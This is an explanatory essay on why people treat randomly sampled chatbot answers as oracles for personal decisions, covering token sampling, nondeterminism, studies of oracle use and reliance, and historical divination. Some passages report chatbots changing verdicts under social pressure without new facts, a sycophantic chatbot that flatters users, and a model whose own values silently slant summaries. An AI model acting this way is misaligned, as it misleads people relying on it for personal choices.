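# Why people treat randomly sampled chatbot answers as oracles when they have a decision to make

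## How does a chatbot produce an answer, and why can the answer change?

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models of text. They build a reply one small piece at a time, usually by drawing each piece at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get different replies. Suppose a person types "Should I quit my job?" and gets a well-argued reply in favour of staying. They then ask the same question in a new conversation and get an equally well-argued reply in favour of leaving, though nothing about the job has changed. Neither reply gives any sign that the other was possible.

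People took such questions to oracles and astrologers long before computers existed. Divination is a procedure for producing signs and interpreting them as answers to questions that ordinary inquiry cannot settle. The person who brings the question is the client. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots to oracles. They study oracle use, which means asking a chatbot for a judgement, interpretation or decision on a subjective personal question, rather than for information or options to inform one's own judgement. By their classification, asking for a plan for this evening is oracle use, but asking for some ways to spend the evening is not.

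Deference is adopting an answer because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement or another source would serve better. A person can defer without harm if the advice happens to be good. Overreliance is harder to establish than deference. Cheng and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied it in tasks such as coding or fact-finding, where they can check whether people followed an incorrect output. The question about the job has no known correct answer to check against.

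### Scores, probabilities and a random draw

A language model works with tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the cycle that produces a reply. The model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question and any earlier conversation, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

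Sampling means choosing each next token at random according to those probabilities. In effect, the computer divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number. A token with a probability of 0.3 is therefore picked about three times in ten.

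The softmax formula gives token *i*, whose score is *z*ᵢ, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly differences between scores affect the probabilities. In a simplified example, the reply about the job can open with only two words, "Stay" with a score of 2 and "Leave" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so "Stay" has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, and "Leave" has 0.27. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by *T* doubles the scores to 4 and 2, so the exponentials become 54.6 and 7.39 and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Two independent replies would open with different words about 39% of the time at the higher temperature and 21% of the time at the lower one.

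As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. Operators can get the same effect with greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token. This makes replies more repeatable but not better founded. If "Stay" scored 1.01 and "Leave" 1.00, greedy decoding would open with "Stay" every time. A user who asked ten times and got ten identical replies would have no way to tell whether the scores were nearly tied or far apart.

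### How one early word can settle the verdict

Each token the decoder picks is added to the text the model uses to score the next token. Once a reply has opened with "Leave", sentences that support leaving become more probable, and the reply goes on to give reasons for leaving. The reader sees one coherent argument, but it is only one sample from the answer distribution, which is the set of answers the model could give to the same question, with the probability of each. Most of the possible replies differ only in phrasing. The share of replies that ends in each recommendation is what matters to a person making a decision.

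In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tracked this distribution through a finished reply from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token, they swapped in every alternative that had at least a 5% chance, up to ten, let the model complete the reply 30 times from there, and counted the final answers. In a question about films, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the reply named a different actress, Mia Sara. The distribution then shifted almost entirely to the wrong name. Confidence could be nearly 100% when measured at the end of such a reply, compared with about 40% at its first token.

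Bigelow and colleagues call such a position a forking token. They found at least one abrupt change in 43% of the general-knowledge exam questions they analysed, in 32% of the multi-step factual questions and in none of the simple coin-flip puzzles, with about 30 questions of each kind. Some forks occurred at tokens that look trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the leading answer depended on whether an opening bracket came next. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar cases from a small Llama model. In one, the solution that continued "There are 4 friends" with a comma left out the birthday host and got the wrong answer, while the solution that continued with "invited" counted the host and got the right one. The paper offers these cases as illustrations and does not test whether the comma itself caused the error.

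*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on personal conflicts, which are closer to career advice than exam questions or arithmetic are. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged the same posts in two ways, giving the verdict either before or after the explanation. Changing only the order changed 22.8% of verdicts. The models more often put the whole blame on one party when they gave the verdict first.

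Many newer models write out long reasoning before the reply, sometimes out of the user's sight. Answers can still vary, but the difference can now start in the reasoning, which is also a sequence of tokens that the decoder can sample like any other text. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, four such models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers altered the format of the request.

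### How often repeated answers disagree

A chatbot can give opposite advice on the same question, but it usually doesn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model the same 2,939 posts three times at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgements about health care, ran each rating question ten times on each of 19 model configurations. The median share of trials in which a configuration gave its most common rating ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. Random choice would have produced 14% or 20%, depending on the length of the scale.

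These averages combine easy cases with close ones. To separate them, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 replies for each of 200 posts and computed the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the five possible verdicts. When the researchers edited the text of a post, the chance of a changed verdict was 15–25% for posts with an entropy near 0.05 and 35–55% for posts at 0.4. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable. People with a finely balanced question are therefore the most likely to get a different answer on a second try, and they may also be the most inclined to ask a chatbot.

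### Why answers differ even without sampling

Sampling is not the only cause, because answers can change even at a temperature of zero, which removes the random choice between words. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models on 500 hard questions from real court cases, each asking which party should win. Given exactly the same text at temperature zero, the models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other.

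In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this residual variation to the way servers group requests. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers behind each token's score. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost tied tokens, and the two replies diverge from that token on.

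The company tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, always at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), making output exactly repeatable slows an open-source system for running models by about 34% on average.

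Changing "Queens" to "New York City" would not mislead anybody, but the courtroom questions show that the verdict can change too. Small differences can grow larger when a chatbot reasons at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may also matter in everyday use, where the temperature is above zero.

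### Wording, stored context and new versions

Sampling and rounding can change the reply to identical input. In practice people seldom enter identical input, and wording has a larger measured effect than either. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed a trivial detail in a post or added an irrelevant sentence, 7.5% of verdicts changed, about as many as when they resubmitted a post unchanged. When they retold the same conflict from another point of view, 24.3% changed. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

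The form of the request affects the answer even more. When the researchers pasted in a post with no instruction to judge it, which is closer to how people write in a chat window, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies offered reassurance and practical advice instead.

A follow-up message can also change the answer. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, asked models 100 questions about break-ups, children, moves, investments and resignations, then pressed them with a second message. In their sample exchange, the question is "Should I quit my job to protect my health?" and the model first chooses "Need more information". It switches to "Yes" after a message that most experts give a different answer, although the message contains no new fact about the job. Some models' answers shifted much more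 than others' under this pressure, and those of OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed.

Stored personal context also changes the input, and the user may not notice. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a system may supplement the visible question with hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and notes kept in memory. If a chatbot has kept a note that its user complained about a manager in March, then in April the model receives that note along with the five-word question about quitting. This variation can improve the answer, since good advice should depend on circumstances. But two friends with different stored notes give the model different inputs even when they type the same question.

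Finally, the provider can replace the model, so a user who returns to the same website after some months may be asking a different one. Any two of the four models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested agreed on between 63% and 77% of the posts, and each was much more consistent with itself than with the others. Those models came from four different companies, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of an update.

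### What a sampled answer can still convey

Unlike a coin's odds, a model's probabilities depend on the question, because training has adjusted its parameters to give higher scores to tokens that fit the context. If a person writes that they haven't signed a contract for the new job and have no savings left, the probability of "Stay" can rise. Randomness still affects which answer the model gives on a given occasion, but the probabilities it draws from reflect what it learned in training.

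*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives the best evidence that chatbots have stable leanings even when their answers vary. Huang put moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials. Some trials asked whether the model approved of a course of action and others whether it opposed it, so a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other. The answers were often inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, was so biased towards the word "no" and the option printed last that the distortion reached 0.91 on a scale where the maximum is 1. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 differently worded forms. Those ratings varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across forms, on a scale from −1 to 1, and agreed well with decisions the models wrote out in free text, which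 suggests that the models had leanings that a single yes or no measured poorly.

Even when a chatbot's answers consistently lean one way, that lean may be biased. *Value Leakage* (2026), which argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers, gives an example similar to the question about quitting. A user is choosing between an interesting current job and a better-paid offer to lead a team, and asks only for research papers on what matters in such a choice. Claude Fable 5 summarised the same article, on how employees reshape their own work, differently from one reply to the next. One summary implied that how interesting either job is could change. Another stressed the freedom a team leader has, which favours the move. A third cast doubt on whether reshaping would help in the new role, and a second model, which graded the summaries, rated this one as strongly in favour of staying.

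How much a user can learn about the model's leaning from one reply depends on the gap between the scores, which the user cannot see. In the two-option example, suppose a reader knows the size of the gap but not which option it favours. At a temperature of 0.5, a single reply of "Stay" makes it about seven times as likely that the model leans towards staying as towards leaving. If the scores had been nearly tied, the same reply would have left the odds close to even. These odds concern only the model's leaning, and whether staying is wise also depends on facts about the job that the five-word prompt did not include.

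## How often do people ask chatbots to judge or decide for them?

Questions like "Should I quit my job?" make up a small part of what people type into chatbots. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took a million random conversations with the chatbot from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified about 6% of those as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

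The figure might be higher elsewhere. *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses* (Nolan, 2025) compared studies by OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that ChatGPT leads in personal use and Claude in business use. The personal share of Claude conversations rises at weekends from around 35%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*. Surveys give larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations. The polling company Ipsos titled a 2025 release "Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice", and that could include people who do so once a year.

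People can ask a chatbot for guidance and still make the decision themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an automated classifier to rate who was in control in nearly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, and the AI did most of the work by itself in 18%. The AI did most of the work in only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance, compared with 58.7% of those about making slide presentations. But the scale measures who directs the conversation, so a patient who lists symptoms, corrects the chatbot twice and then fully accepts its conclusion could still count as leading.

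### Four oracle roles and their counterparts

Cheng and colleagues classified the requests themselves. They started from nine roles that an earlier study had found in relationship advice, merged and broadened them, and tested them on batches of 100 real messages until no new role appeared. They ended with four tasks, two concerning the user's beliefs and two concerning the user's actions. Each task has an oracle role and a non-oracle counterpart. The examples are theirs.

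| Task | Oracle role | Example | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator | "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator | "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
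| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself to others | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The team set the rules to undercount requests to judge or decide. A request for "a good place to start" counts as "strategist" because it doesn't ask for one definitive course of action. The typology excludes factual questions, fiction, impersonal business writing and messages that only confide a feeling.

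In the belief tasks, though, the oracle role includes many ordinary ways of asking a question. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as an interpreter request, while "List common reasons for procrastination" does not. Most people would ask a friend the first question without meaning to give up their own judgement, and few would think to type the second. In both public collections the team analysed, more than 90% of belief questions were classed as oracle requests, compared with roughly half of action questions. The higher figure may reflect how people normally phrase questions as much as any wish to be told what to think.

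Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the messages into categories. Two human annotators checked 219 of its labels and agreed with 72% and 74% of them, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. Agreement was among the lowest for the interpreter category, where one annotator confirmed 9 of 30 labels and the other confirmed 14. Some of the other messages in that group were evaluator requests, which also count as oracle use, so these errors affect the overall count less. Each annotator confirmed 78% of the messages that the model had classed as oracle use.

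### Two public collections of chats

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues filtered its English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, about 1.8 million, for personal or subjective prompts. That left 60,376 prompts, of which 18% fitted one of the eight roles. The rest included creative writing, coding and plain statements.

Over those 14 months, the oracle share did not change significantly, either among subjective personal questions or among all prompts. Among the subjective questions, the shares of interpreter and evaluator requests grew and the share of strategist requests shrank. The evidence for the two increases is weak. Each had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if nothing had changed, a trend at least this strong would still appear about one time in 25, and testing eight roles made such a chance result more likely. When the team gave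 each user equal weight instead of each message, the rise in evaluator requests was no longer significant. The evidence for the fall in strategist requests is stronger, with a p-value of 0.004.

The answer also depends on whether ghost-writing is counted. If both writing roles are excluded, the oracle share of subjective questions in WildChat rose, but the oracle share of all prompts still did not. WildChat is an imperfect guide to ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues note that it over-represents heavy users, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes it as skewed towards casual and creative use.

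The second collection, ThoughtTrace, dates from 2026 and holds 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. Of these prompts, 38% fitted one of the roles, about twice the WildChat figure. The two collections cover different people and different kinds of conversation, so the difference is not evidence of growth. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of 8 turns per conversation in its own collection and 2 in WildChat.

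Unlike WildChat, ThoughtTrace records who the users are. The rate of oracle requests was higher among men than women, among people aged 34 or under than older people, and among those who used AI at least weekly than those who used it less. When all the traits were included in one statistical model, only age and gender still predicted oracle use. Neither education nor topic made a significant difference.

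### Chat histories from 52 people

Neither collection is suited to following one person over several years. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that lets people upload their whole ChatGPT or Claude history, uses Gemini to label the messages, and returns only the labels, not the text. They screened for Americans who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. Of 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. Their histories contained 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. About 22% were subjective personal questions.

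The oracle share of those questions rose. When the team compared each person only with their own earlier messages, the odds that a subjective question was an oracle request went up by 40% a year. If half of someone's subjective questions were oracle requests at the start, about 58% would be a year later. Interpreter and decision-maker requests both became more common, while strategist requests became less common.

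As a share of all messages, however, oracle requests stayed flat. To see how both results can hold, suppose a user sends 100 messages in one year, including 10 oracle requests and 10 other subjective questions. At the study's average rates of change, she would send about 200 messages the next year, including 23 oracle requests and 16 other subjective questions. Her oracle requests would more than double, rising from 50% to 58% of her subjective questions but only from 10% to 11% of all her messages.

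The odds that a message was a ghost-writing request roughly halved each year. Excluding the writing roles, though, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by 30% a year. So it seems that these people increasingly asked chatbots to interpret, judge and choose, while asking them less often to compose personal messages. In the last two years of the data, the odds of an evaluator request about doubled each year in both work and relationships, the two largest subject areas, but the odds of a decision-maker request did not change significantly in either.

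These trends come from few people, especially early on. The first three months contain 82 messages from three participants, and the last three contain 23,714 from all 52. Everyone in the study already used chatbots for personal matters. The chatbots also changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, and it is impossible to tell from chat logs how much of a trend comes from changes in the users and how much from changes in the chatbots.

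When asked why they took personal questions to a chatbot, 81% of the participants said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgemental.

### What users thought they were asking for

Before uploading their records, the participants ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked deliberator second and decision-maker third, but in their records decision-maker came first and deliberator came second to last. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles.

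Some of this gap may come from the survey's wording, which described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment." A person who had read up on mortgage rates before buying a house could tick that, even though the typology excludes factual questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the roles differently from how the classifier applied them. They also report that 92% of participants, after seeing their labelled histories, agreed that the report accurately reflected their use.

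Two-thirds expressed surprise at how often they asked AI what to think or do. One had known that they used AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time" for this. Another "felt a little gross". A third person said they tend to ask AI to make decisions when stressed, and go back to working things out themselves when life calms down. Asked about their overall use of AI, 25 said it was about right, 23 said it was more than they would like and 4 said it was less than they would like. Asked how a chatbot should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their thinking and 6 leaned towards direction.

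When describing one change they would make, 19 of the 52 participants said they would use chatbots less as oracles, but nobody checked whether they did. The researchers had taken care never to suggest that such use was harmful. But the tool called the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". These labels may have influenced the answers, since few people would want to find that most of their use was of the first kind.

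### Does the partner invite the question?

People might ask chatbots for verdicts because of what they believe about AI, or because of how chatbots talk. To test the first possibility, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to take a job offer or get back in touch with a lost friend. The researchers told 266 of them that their partner was an AI and 254 that it was another participant. Every partner was actually one of three recent language models. For the second group, the researchers instructed the model to play a human and added realistic delays to its messages.

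People who thought they were talking to an AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a person. About 65% of the first group and 51% of the second made at least one such request. The difference remained after the researchers excluded 68 people who found it hard to believe their partner was human.

However, the partners differed in more than the label. A model playing an ordinary person writes differently from a model acting as an assistant, and people may ask less of a partner who doesn't sound like an adviser. Comparing only each person's second message, sent after a single reply, limits this problem. The gap was still there, at 16.9% against 7.9%, but that one reply could have caused it.

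*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without the role-play. Participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT and others with a real person, and the researchers told everyone truthfully which it was. People again asked the AI for advice more often, including by asking open questions about what they should do. The advisers also behaved differently in this experiment, with the AI writing an average of 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that they had one. The result makes it less likely that the earlier gap arose only because a model was imitating a person, but it doesn't show how much the label matters by itself. The final donations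 did not differ significantly between the groups.

Greater trust does not explain the gap in the label experiment either, because participants rated the supposed AI and the supposed human as about equally trustworthy. Asking a machine to decide for you may be less awkward than asking a stranger, which would fit the reasons the 52 donors gave. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI in warmer metaphors beforehand were more likely to make an oracle request.

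On the second possibility, the team reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to one of three chatbots. The sycophantic one tended to agree with and flatter users, the challenging one challenged what they said, and the balanced one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because researchers had assigned the chatbots at random, the difference is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects what people ask of it. The effect is small, about one message in a hundred, and flattery can't fully explain it, since the challenging chatbot received a similar share of oracle requests to the sycophantic one.

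Cheng and colleagues found that both the sycophantic and the challenging chatbot gave verdicts, meaning interpretations and decisions, more often than the balanced one. They suggest that verdicts may lead users to ask for more of them. They later trained models to give fewer verdicts, but did not test whether users' questions changed. If each verdict made another request more likely, one would also expect the three groups to grow further apart in how often they asked for verdicts over the three weeks, but they did not.

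### Submission and dependence

A request for a chatbot to judge or decide can be casual. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for stronger signs of deference in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations, so the researchers saw only totals and summaries. One scale measured authority projection, which is treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. At the mild level a user might write "you're the expert on this", at the moderate level "you know better than me", and at the severe level "I submit to your wisdom completely". Another scale measured reliance and dependency, from habitual checking, through distress when the AI is unavailable, to being unable to get through the day without it.

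Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem was vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. Severe authority projection was much rarer, though every severe category appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The team also rated whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found severe cases on each scale in less than one conversation in a thousand. The action scale is closest to oracle use because it covers users who hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

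Severe reliance could extend to trivial decisions. In the group of conversations the paper describes, users asked "should I shower or eat first" and dismissed therapy or family as inadequate. Users who treated Claude as an authority most often treated it as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. A few of the summaries mention tarot and astrology.

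The ratings and summaries call for some caution. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale. The classifier for authority projection also picked up many conversations of the opposite kind, in which users made the AI call them "Master". Claude also wrote the summaries, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that summaries from this tool sometimes give the worst interpretation of a conversation, partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harm.

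The researchers analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where a user had visibly acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The paper doesn't give separate ratings for authority projection or reliance. People who rate conversations are a self-selected group, and their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a more reserved answer.

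### From the question to the decision

These records don't show how often people did what the chatbot told them. Someone may ask for a verdict out of curiosity, or to see how they feel about it, and then ignore it. Asking for five options is not oracle use, but the person may take the first one without thinking about it. Messages that only describe a problem don't count as requests, though the reply may well contain a verdict.

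Transcripts also leave out most of the other advice people get. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned having turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or unwanted action in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers treat the figure as a minimum because it includes only people who acted, regretted it and said so in the same conversation.

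The label experiment came a little closer to measuring influence, because participants recorded their leanings before and after the chat. Those who made at least one oracle request shifted more than those who made none. The verdicts may have caused the larger shift, or people who were less decided to begin with may have been both more likely to ask for a verdict and easier to sway. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI made far more oracle requests than the others, but their leanings shifted no more on average.

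## How did divination turn a chance event into an answer people would act on?

People usually consulted a diviner to settle a practical question, such as who had caused an illness, whether a spouse had been unfaithful, or where to hunt. In many societies the diviner answered by using something nobody present could predict, such as whether a chicken would die or how many seeds were in a handful. The outcome had meaning only because the participants had agreed beforehand which answer it would stand for, or because the diviner knew a code that linked outcomes to answers. The client then had to find the answer credible enough to act on.

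Hong (2025), in *Divination*, distinguishes this technical divination, in which someone interprets signs, from inspired divination, in which a god speaks through a person. The distinction goes back at least to Plato.

### The Zande poison oracle

The Azande live in South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard worked among them in the late 1920s and described their poison oracle, *benge*, in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic Among the Azande* (1937). The Azande saw witchcraft as an ordinary cause of illness and misfortune, and thought a person could be a witch without knowing it. A sick man therefore had reason to ask which of his neighbours was harming him.

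The client, normally a married man, brought chickens to a quiet place in the bush. One man mixed the poison, a powder made from a forest creeper, with water and squeezed a dose into a bird's beak. Another man, the questioner, addressed the poison, describing the case and stating what each outcome would mean. In an example from Evans-Pritchard that Hong quotes, the questioner asks the poison to kill the fowl if a man, X, has committed adultery and to spare it if he is innocent. The fowl dies. The questioner then reverses the terms for a second bird, asking the poison to spare it if the first answer was true. The second bird survives, so the guilty verdict stands. Everyone there can read the result without an expert, because they have heard the terms and can see whether the bird is alive.

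Hong points out that the reversal guards against poison that is too strong or too weak. Very strong poison would kill both birds and very weak poison would kill neither, and neither result counts as a verdict. The reversal also makes the two verdicts equally likely if each bird dies with the same probability *d*, whatever the question and whatever happened to the other bird. A guilty verdict needs a death followed by a survival, and an innocent verdict needs a survival followed by a death, so each has probability *d*(1 − *d*). If the poison kills 80% of birds, each verdict has a 16% chance and the remaining 68% of trials give no verdict. John von Neumann published the same method in 1951 for getting fair results from a biased coin. Assuming a constant *d* is an idealisation, since an operator could vary the dose from bird to bird.

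The Azande believed that good poison killed or spared the bird according to the facts, not by chance. A man who had identified a witch could have a wing of the dead fowl sent to the accused, who would usually blow water over it and declare that he bore no ill will. This response fitted the belief that witches may be unaware of what they do. In legal matters such as adultery, a verdict reached before a chief could have the force of law.

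### Malagasy sikidy

In sikidy, a form of divination practised in Madagascar, a long calculation separates the random event from the answer. Sikidy derives from methods that Arab traders brought to the island in the Middle Ages. Clients ask the diviner about the source of a misfortune, the fate of a newborn child or the plan for an annual migration.

The diviner takes a handful of dried seeds without counting them and removes two at a time until one or two are left. One seed remains if the handful held an odd number and two if it held an even number. The diviner does this sixteen times, and these draws are the only random part of the procedure. The diviner then lays out the remainders in a four-by-four grid, which has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible arrangements.

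The grid's four rows and four columns give eight figures of four entries each. The diviner then combines figures in a fixed order to produce eight more. To combine two figures, he adds them entry by entry and puts down one seed where the total is odd and two where it is even. For example, the columns 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, 2, 1, 1 combine to give 1, 2, 2, 1.

Diviners can check their arithmetic because one of the later figures combines all four rows and all four columns of the grid. Every entry contributes to that figure twice, once through its row and once through its column, so the figure must have an even number of seeds. A diviner who counts an odd number has made a mistake.

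The positions in the finished layout stand for things such as the client, wealth, children and enemies. Each of the sixteen possible figures has a rank, "prince" or "slave", and belongs to a "land". The diviner compares the figures that bear on the question, treating princes as more powerful than slaves. Two diviners who start from the same grid must get the same sixteen figures, but they could still disagree about what the figures mean for the client. The consultation often ends with an instruction, such as to make a sacrifice to ward off misfortune.

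### Drawing lots

People can cast lots without a calculation or a diviner. In the Acts of the Apostles, Jesus's followers need to replace Judas. They put forward two men, Joseph Barsabbas and Matthias, and pray to God to show which he has chosen. They cast lots, the lot falls on Matthias, and he joins the eleven apostles. The group has already narrowed the field by ordinary judgement, so they use chance only for the final choice.

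In the Book of Jonah, sailors caught in a storm cast lots to find out who has brought it on them, and the lot falls on Jonah. The sailors treat this as a reason to question him, and they throw him overboard only after he confesses that he is running away from God.

People also draw lots without thinking the outcome reveals anything. Two heirs who toss a coin for their mother's clock want a fair way to decide who gets it, and neither thinks the coin shows who should have it. Drawing lots is divination only when the participants take the result as a sign of a hidden fact or of somebody's will, as the apostles did.

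### Inspired speech at Delphi

At Delphi, in central Greece, cities and private individuals put questions to the Pythia, the priestess of Apollo, who replied in words on the god's behalf. She did not use seeds or lots to choose her reply. Some historians think Delphi also offered consultations by drawing beans, but the evidence is slight.

The client often had to work out what the words meant. When Croesus, king of Lydia, asked about invading Persia, he was famously told that a great empire would fall, which could have meant Persia's or his own. Plato nevertheless preferred inspired divination, because he thought people who interpret signs are prone to error. The classicist Peter Struck, whose 2016 book Hong discusses, suggests that divination gave Greeks a way to express what they knew without being aware of how they knew it. That could apply to a priestess's speech, but it is harder to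 apply to a lot drawn at random.

Speech also gives a dishonest person more room to shape the answer. Herodotus tells how Cleomenes, a king of Sparta, had the Pythia bribed. She declared his fellow king Demaratus illegitimate, and Demaratus lost the throne. When the bribery came to light, she lost her office.

The anthropologist David Zeitlyn distinguishes agentive divination, in which a god or spirit supplies the answer, from calculatory divination, in which rules produce it. This distinction is separate from the one between technical and inspired methods. For example, the apostles' method was technical because they used a random device, but also agentive because they believed that God had made the choice.

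### Could a random choice be a better choice?

Omar Khayyam Moore's *Divination: A New Perspective* (1957) argued that randomness may improve a decision. Barrett and Doughty (1999), in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*, call it a classic analysis. Moore wrote about the Naskapi and their neighbours, caribou hunters in Quebec and Labrador. They heated a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals, held it in a set position and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt.

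Hunters who choose where to hunt themselves are likely to return to places where they have done well, and the animals may become scarce there or learn to stay away. The cracks depend on the bone, the fire and the weather, so they are unlikely to match the pattern of past hunts. Hunters who obey them may avoid habits that the animals could learn.

The reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Suppose a herd can feed in a northern or a southern valley and avoids whichever one the hunters favour. If the hunters always go north, they find nothing, but if they toss a fair coin to choose a valley, they find the herd half the time, wherever it goes.

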